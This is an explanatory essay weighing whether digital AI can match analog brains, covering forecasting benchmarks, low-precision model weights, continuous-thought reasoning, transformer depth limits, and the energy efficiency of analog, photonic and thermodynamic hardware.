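Forecasting contests avoid leaked answers because the events haven't happened yet. Entrants give probabilities for questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in the next quarter. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent for something that does happen scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that in October 2025 the best language model averaged 0.101 on one benchmark, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments.

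Bots have since caught up. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to people and machines. One of its own bots came 37th out of 551 in summer 2025 and 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026. Those ranks overstate how well the bots did, because many people answer only a few questions. Among entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bots came 37th out of 51 and 33rd out of 54. No AI had won the contest until September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places, as the news agency AFP reported the following month.

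In a separate Metaculus comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, for questions from May to August 2026.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from another benchmark. *The copier line* disputes what that benchmark measures. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, which is itself a forecast. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Because copying the price works so well, the test is a poor measure of independent judgment in both people and programs.

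Landgrebe and Smith's argument about non-ergodic processes implies that models trained on the past should be bad at forecasting world events, which are about as open and changeable as anything a model could face. The bots make many mistakes, but in the Metaculus contests the best of them make about as many as skilled people do.

### How many bits does a weight need?

Language models also let us test whether intelligent performance depends on finely graded quantities. A model stores its abilities in its weights, which often number in the many billions. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different patterns. If fine gradations were essential, storing each weight in far fewer bits should ruin the model.

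Eldar Kurtic and colleagues tested lower-precision number formats on Meta's Llama 3.1 models in a 2025 conference paper, using more than half a million evaluations. 8-bit floating-point numbers caused essentially no loss of accuracy. 8-bit whole numbers lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percent, and 4-bit whole numbers did about as well when they were used only for the weights and not for the signals between units. Ruikang Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that models that reason in long written steps also keep their accuracy with 4-bit weights. With fewer bits, the risk of serious errors rose, particularly on hard problems.

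Both studies rounded the weights of a finished model. Training at low precision is harder, because the correction to a weight can be smaller than the gap between two available values. In September 2025, Nvidia described how it had trained a model with 12 billion weights in a 4-bit format. The format has only fifteen values:

0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

Each group of sixteen numbers shares a scale factor. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.12 and three of the others are −0.047, 0.031 and 0.004. Dividing these four by a scale of 0.02 gives 6, −2.35, 1.55 and 0.2, which round to 6, −2, 1.5 and 0. Multiplying by the scale gives 0.12, −0.04, 0.03 and 0. The weight of 0.004 has become 0, and the weight of −0.047 is off by 15 percent.

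The model nevertheless learned almost as well as one trained in 8 bits. After ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), it scored 62.58 percent on a difficult test of general knowledge, compared with 62.62 percent for the 8-bit version. The model did slightly worse at coding. Nvidia had to keep some sensitive layers at higher precision, along with a master copy of the weights that accumulated the small corrections, and used stochastic rounding for part of the calculation. By December 2025 the company was using this format to train the larger models in its Nemotron 3 series.

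In April 2025 Microsoft released a model with about two billion weights, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. Three possible values amount to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per weight. The model averaged 54.2 percent across a range of tests, compared with 55.2 percent for a 16-bit model of similar size from Alibaba. Its weights took up less than a sixth as much memory as the Alibaba model's. The two models had different designs and training data, so the comparison is only approximate. Microsoft's method keeps more precise weights during training and uses 8 bits for the signals between units.

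Coarse weights can work because each unit adds thousands of inputs. If 4,096 inputs all push a unit in the same direction, and each weight has an independent error of 10 percent, the error in the total is about 10/√4,096, or 0.16 percent. When the inputs largely cancel, this averaging helps much less, which may be why some layers need more bits.

Precision still matters, however. In 2024, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs and found that training with fewer bits has much the same effect as using a smaller model. They also found that rounding a trained model's weights does more damage when the model has learned from more data. So extra bits hold useful information, but a designer can often get the same benefit by adding weights. Barrett and van Rossum's calculation about synapses is consistent with this.

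These models write, program and answer hard questions with weights about as coarse as the synapses that Bartol and colleagues measured in rats. This undermines the idea that such tasks require very finely graded quantities, though it doesn't prove that brains could manage with 4-bit synapses.

### Reasoning without words

Language may be another bottleneck. A model that reasons step by step writes one token at a time. Before each token, its network produces a vector, a long list of numbers, and converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model then picks one token, which becomes the next input. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the vector has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. A choice among its 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits. Someone who thinks digital symbols are too limited for thought might expect a model to reason better without putting each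 step into words.

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, tested this in December 2024 with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought." During part of its reasoning, the model feeds the vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. They trained GPT-2 to do this by starting with written reasoning and gradually replacing the written steps with vectors.

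On a logic test that requires finding a route through a web of made-up facts, Coconut scored 97 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning, and used fewer than a third as many steps. But on school math problems, it scored 34 percent, below the 43 percent for written reasoning.

Hanlin Zhu and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation for the success on logic in 2025. They studied how a model can find out whether a chain of arrows leads from one point to another. Suppose that arrows run from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, and the question is whether A leads to E. A model that writes one point at a time has to choose between B and C. If it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back. A vector can represent several points at once, as the sum of a separate vector for each. Ignoring scale, the model's successive thoughts are then

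A, then A + B + C, then A + B + C + D + E.

The last one contains E, so the answer is yes. Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers can search this way in D steps, where D is the number of arrows in the longest of the shortest routes between points in the graph. (A transformer is the type of network that most language models use.) The best known method with written tokens takes a number of steps that grows as n², where n is the number of points. For a graph with 100 points and a D of 10, the transformer would take 10 steps and the method with written tokens would take on the order of 10,000, though nobody has proved that written tokens need so many. Zhu and colleagues also found that models learned to hold several routes at once without any training signal for doing so.

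A "continuous" thought of this kind is still a list of digits in a computer's memory. Its advantage comes from representing a whole set of points in one step, which doesn't require continuity. An ordinary program can record which of 100 points a search has reached with 100 yes-or-no bits, one per point. At each step, it can mark every point one arrow away from those already reached, a standard method called breadth-first search.

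Continuous reasoning looked less impressive in later tests outside such puzzles. In 2025 Chünhung Wu and colleagues studied a related method that feeds a model a blend of possible tokens, and found that models mostly followed the strongest token and ignored the others. Natasha Butt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models of up to eight billion weights to reason with blended tokens on math problems. Those models were as accurate on a single attempt as models trained with ordinary tokens, and did better when both had 32 attempts. Training with blended tokens and then reasoning in ordinary ones worked best. So far, reasoning without words has helped with particular kinds of search, and in some cases with training, but it hasn't enabled models to do a range of tasks that models using words can't.

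### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Transformers have a mathematically exact limit on how many calculations they can do one after another to produce a token. Each layer does a huge number of calculations in parallel, but the signal passes through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred.

Shuffling cups shows why the order matters. Suppose five cups in a row are labeled A to E, and someone swaps the first and second, then the second and fifth, then the first and third. The row changes as follows:

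ABCDE → BACDE → BECDA → CEBDA.

Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so doing them in order takes as many steps as there are swaps. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the shuffle, while the number of layers doesn't.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2022 that a transformer with fixed depth and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems that certain shallow circuits can solve. These circuits have a fixed number of layers and at most polynomially many gates, including gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Most computer scientists believe that no circuits of this type can track five cups through shuffles of any length. If they are right, a transformer that has to answer immediately will fail on long enough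 shuffles, however its developers train it.

Writing down intermediate steps removes the obstacle. If the model writes the new order of the cups after each swap, it only has to do one swap at a time, and the text serves as its memory. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do 100,000 layers of calculation in sequence. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers that can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues obtained a related result in 2024 for transformers that use numbers with a fixed number of bits. These transformers can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s without intermediate steps, but with T steps they can carry out any circuit of about T gates. The team also trained small transformers to combine shuffles, and they became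 much more accurate when they wrote out the steps.

The theorems explain why early language models, which usually answered at once, failed at simple tasks that involve many steps in sequence. A few lines of ordinary code running on the same chips can track the cups for as long as anyone likes, so those failures aren't evidence against digital machines in general. Using smooth analog units wouldn't remove the limit. Wolfgang Maass, Georg Schnitger and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1991 that networks of such units compute exactly the same yes-or-no functions as networks of units that output only 0 or 1, given a fixed number of layers, polynomially many units and weights of moderate size.

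## Analog and digital hardware compared: energy, speed and precision

A critic of digital computers could accept that digital and analog machines compute the same functions, but argue that analog machines use far less energy or time. If thinking takes a brain very little of either but would take a digital machine more than anyone has, digital general intelligence would be possible in principle but not in practice. To test this argument, we need a fair measure of the resources an analog computation uses, and elapsed time is a poor one.

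### Why a stopwatch misleads

An analog computer runs the same program faster if its integrators work faster. On the machines that Ulmann and colleagues describe, an integrator set to speed 10 does in a tenth of a second what one set to speed 1 does in a second. The settings range from about 100 to 10,000, and some single-chip designs exceed a million.

In theory, an analog computation can be sped up without limit. If a circuit follows y′ = f(y), we can add a quantity z that starts at 1 and follows z′ = z, and change the first equation to y′ = f(y) × z. Since z = e^t, the new circuit reaches at time t the state that the old one reached at time e^t − 1. A computation that took a million seconds (over 11 days) now takes 13.8 seconds. But by then z has grown to a million, and if z is a voltage, no ordinary circuit can produce it.

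In *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, Bournez, Graça and Pouly therefore measured how far the machine's state travels, counting all its variables. For example, the state of the two-integrator circuit that produces a sine and a cosine moves around a circle. Running the circuit ten times faster gives ten times as many laps a second, but each lap is still 2π units long. In the accelerated circuit, z alone travels a distance of a million, so the apparent speedup disappears by this measure.

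A Turing machine can solve a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time if and only if some system of polynomial differential equations can solve it along a path of polynomial length. The input sets the starting point, and one variable reaches 1 or more for "yes" and −1 or less for "no." The coefficients can be fractions, so the equations don't need uncomputable constants. *The complexity of computing in continuous time* (Blanc and Bournez, 2024) proves that the link between a digital machine's memory and an analog machine's precision also holds for numerically stable differential equations.

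This supports the extended Church-Turing thesis for a large class of analog machines. A machine in this class can't solve a problem exponentially faster than every digital method unless some quantity in it becomes exponentially large. Bournez, Graça and Pouly conjecture that every physically realistic "macroscopic" computer has the same limit. The restriction to macroscopic computers allows for quantum computers, which most researchers expect to violate the extended thesis.

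The conjecture goes well beyond the proof, which covers only polynomial equations. A polynomial increase in steps can also make a computation impractical, since squaring a billion steps gives 10^18. So the theorem rules out an exponential advantage for these machines, but a brain could still be thousands of times more efficient than a digital computer. Only comparisons of real hardware can show how large the difference is.

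### The price of another bit

Analog circuits use little energy at low precision because the electrical behavior of their components performs the arithmetic. In one design, in-memory computing, a grid of devices stores a neural network's weights as conductances. The current through each device is its voltage times its conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. For example, 0.2 and 0.1 volts across conductances of 30 and 50 microsiemens produce currents of 6 and 5 microamperes, which total 11. The grid does many such sums at once without moving the weights, whereas digital chips use much of their energy moving weights between memory and processor.

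Von Neumann pointed out that higher precision requires more resources. If random noise limits an analog circuit's precision and engineers average it out, going from 8 bits to 12 takes 256 times as many readings, while a digital adder needs only about 50 percent more parts. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) reports that analog circuits need fewer resources than digital ones at low precision but more at high precision.

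Current analog memory is well suited to low-precision work. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM device with a precision approaching 6 bits, or 64 levels. That is a little finer than the roughly two dozen synapse sizes in the rat hippocampus.

Engineers can get more precision by splitting numbers into digits. The number 173 is 10 × 16 + 13, so two devices with 16 levels each can store it as 10 and 13. To multiply 173 by 7, the devices produce 70 and 91, and a digital circuit calculates 16 × 70 + 91 = 1,211.

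Repeated correction can also make an analog result more precise. Suppose an analog circuit solves 3x = 1, but its answers are always 2 percent too large, so it gives 0.34. A digital processor calculates that 3 × 0.34 is 0.02 too much, and the analog circuit solves 3d = −0.02 to find a correction of −0.0068. The new answer is 0.3332, and another round gives 0.333336. Each round makes the error 50 times smaller, even though the analog circuit is still off by 2 percent each time.

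One of these two methods represents numbers by digits, and the other uses a digital processor to measure the remaining error. An analog machine that needs high precision therefore tends to become a hybrid of analog and digital.

### Measured and projected savings

Ulmann and colleagues compared REDAC, a programmable analog computer, with a laptop processor, Intel's Core i7-13700H. They solved equations for a shock wave, a vibrating string and Lorenz's chaotic system. REDAC's circuits ran for 50 to 400 milliseconds and finished 1.7 to 3.6 times faster than the processor. For the shock wave, the speed advantage grew from 3.3-fold to 10.3-fold as the number of points in space rose from 8 to 32, because each point had its own integrator. Bigger problems require more hardware on REDAC instead of more time, so a simulation with a million variables would need a million integrators.

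REDAC's answers were rough. The string's position was off by up to 6 percent of its amplitude in the first cycle, and the error grew after that. On a small quantum Fourier transform, REDAC was slower than the processor and used more energy. On the other three problems, the processor appeared to use 1.8 to 3.8 times as much energy as REDAC. However, Ulmann and colleagues measured the processor's consumption but estimated REDAC's from the power ratings of its parts, and they warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Six of them work for the company that makes REDAC.

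Analog designs for AI promise much larger savings, often for only one part of a system. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes analog circuits for attention, the step in which a language model compares a new token with earlier ones. The circuits store values in 3 bits, take 4-bit inputs and give 5-bit outputs. In simulations, a model with this hardware performed about as well as GPT-2. The team estimated that attention would take up to 100,000 times less energy and up to 100 times less time than on graphics processors (GPUs). Ulmann and colleagues, who include one of the designers, estimated up to 10,000 times less energy. Neither energy estimate covers the rest of the model. If attention used half of a model's energy, eliminating that use would only halve the total.

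Converting signals between analog and digital form can also use more energy than the analog calculation itself. Leroux and colleagues avoided most of this energy use by passing signals between circuits as pulses of varying length.

Optical chips calculate with interfering beams of light. *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) describes one that handles up to 60 billion symbols a second with an average error of 3.9 percent. It sorted irises into species with an accuracy above 83.3 percent. Simple digital programs usually exceed 90 percent on this classic exercise.

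The energy figures for optical chips depend heavily on what researchers include. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives the efficiency of two such chips, PACE and Taichi. For a digital baseline, *Efficient lattice field theory simulation using adaptive normalizing flow* (2025) puts a state-of-the-art GPU at 0.549 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each multiplication and addition. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) estimates 36.5 picojoules for its own optical design. The table's figures for PACE and Taichi count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as is usual.

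| Hardware | Picojoules per multiplication and addition |
|---|---|
| Taichi, chip only | 0.0125 |
| PACE, without its laser | 0.48 |
| GPU | 0.55 |
| PACE, with its laser | 0.84 |
| Photonic convolutional network (estimate) | 36.5 |

PACE uses less energy than the GPU only if we leave out the laser it needs. The photonic convolutional network uses 66 times as much energy per operation as the GPU in the table, yet the paper reports that it uses 220 to 330 times less than Nvidia's GPUs. For both figures to hold, Nvidia's GPUs would have to use at least 8,000 picojoules per operation, which might happen if the network was too small to keep most of the chip busy. The calculations may also differ in precision, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

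The largest projected energy savings are for thermodynamic computers, which use random thermal motion to calculate. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that such a computer could recognize a handwritten digit with less than a ten-millionth of the energy a digital machine needs, but the hardware doesn't exist yet. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how much energy and time these machines can save without losing accuracy. Reaching those limits generally requires knowing the answer in advance, but the paper also presents methods that come close without that knowledge.

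Ulmann and colleagues use the term "soft analog supremacy" for an advantage on one fully specified task, with all overheads included. "Hard analog supremacy" would mean that an analog machine's resource use grows more slowly with problem size than that of the best known digital method, across a family of problems. They describe the REDAC and attention results as soft claims. Soft supremacy could make analog chips a good investment, but only hard supremacy would suggest that digital machines fall further behind as problems get bigger.

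### The brain's power supply

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta quotes an estimate of 17 watts for the brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is nearly 120,000 times as much.

The ratio is hard to interpret because a cluster can serve many people at once. If 100,000 people shared it, each would account for 20 watts. The energy used per task also depends on how long the task takes. A brain uses 17 watt-hours in an hour of work, while a 700-watt chip that did the same work in one minute would use about 12. The energy used for learning is also hard to compare. A brain uses about 3,000 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years at that rate, and a person can't directly transfer what they have learned to someone else, whereas a company can train a model once and run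 it for millions of users. A brain also needs a body, and the rest of the body at rest uses about four times as much energy as the brain.

Brains are still remarkably efficient, especially for tasks that digital systems do badly or can't yet do. But it isn't clear how much of this efficiency comes from analog signals. Brains also store information where they use it, and most neurons are silent most of the time. Digital chips can adopt both features.

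### Knowledge that dies with the machine

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued that the extra energy digital machines use has a benefit, because exactly the same model can run on many machines and survive when any of them fails. This is possible because small differences between chips don't affect the computation. An analog machine can save energy by using the quirks of its own hardware, but then its knowledge works only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware fails.

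Identical copies of a model can also pool what they learn. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies, and training on different data would raise it by 0.04 in one and lower it by 0.01 in the other. Both can adopt the average change and set the weight to 0.515. This works because the weight does the same job in both copies. Thousands of copies can learn from different data in this way, which Hinton thinks is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

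An analog machine has to teach another by example, as people do, which is much slower than copying weights. A text of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 15,600 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary, while a billion 16-bit weights hold 16 billion bits.

Experience with analog chips supports Hinton's point about copying. Ulmann and colleagues explain that because devices vary, engineers have to train or at least adjust a network on the particular chip that will run it, and may have to retrain it as the weights drift. Leroux and colleagues faced a similar problem even in simulation. When they first moved a trained model to their circuits, its perplexity was 1,757, equivalent to choosing the next token from 1,757 equally likely options. Rescaling the signals in each layer cut this to 21.

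Hinton also noted that no learning method for analog hardware scales as well as backpropagation, the standard method for digital networks. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and mismatched analog parts make that calculation inaccurate. One alternative is equilibrium propagation, in which the circuit settles once by itself and again while a weak signal nudges its outputs toward the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference in the squared voltage across its own device between the two settled states. This method works well with imperfect parts, but the weights it produces still suit only that circuit.

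Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation probably acquires knowledge far better than biological computation does. If he is right, the properties that make digital machines inefficient also give them an advantage in intelligence.

### Is living tissue the only affordable material?

Chirimuuta argues that only brain-like material can do what brains do at an acceptable cost. The argument doesn't depend on uncomputable processes:

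1. Evolution had to keep the brain's energy use low.
2. The cheapest way to process information is to use as many of a material's physical properties as possible.
3. A system that works this way depends on the details of its material, so reproducing all its abilities in a very different material would be extremely expensive.
4. So human-like general intelligence isn't feasible on digital hardware.

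To illustrate the second step, Chirimuuta compares two ways of signaling with an arm. A code that uses only "up" and "down" gives one bit, while one that uses the arm's angle gives many more but is harder to transfer to an object that doesn't bend. Digital computers, by contrast, ignore most of what their material does, and spend energy on fans and other measures to stop it from interfering.

Chirimuuta thinks this leaves engineers with two bad options. Ordinary neural networks are practical to run but leave out the brain's chemistry, and with it many of its abilities. Simulating the chemistry could in principle capture those abilities, but would take far too much computing power at the scale of a brain.

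The argument gives a good reason to expect that copying a brain in detail would take a lot of energy. It is less convincing about which details matter. Evolution may have used a chemical process because it needed little energy, even if a simpler process could do the same job with more. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can leave out, and that nobody has estimated how much computation a model of a neural circuit's chemical and electrical signals would need. Without such an estimate, we can't tell whether the obstacle is today's electricity supply or something no technology could overcome.

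General intelligence also doesn't require copying the brain's method. Chirimuuta's conclusion is about machines that approximate the brain's algorithms and have human capacities such as consciousness and understanding. Chirimuuta allows that digital networks may already have an "alien form of information processing" that we might call intelligence. Digital models have proved deep theorems and matched skilled forecasters without simulating brain chemistry, and some were trained with much lower numerical precision than scientific programs use. They still lack many human abilities, but a different or less demanding method than the brain's might provide these too.

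Even a large fixed cost might be affordable. If a digital system needed the whole 2-megawatt cluster to do one person's work, its electricity would cost $200 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is too much for most jobs but less than many specialists charge.
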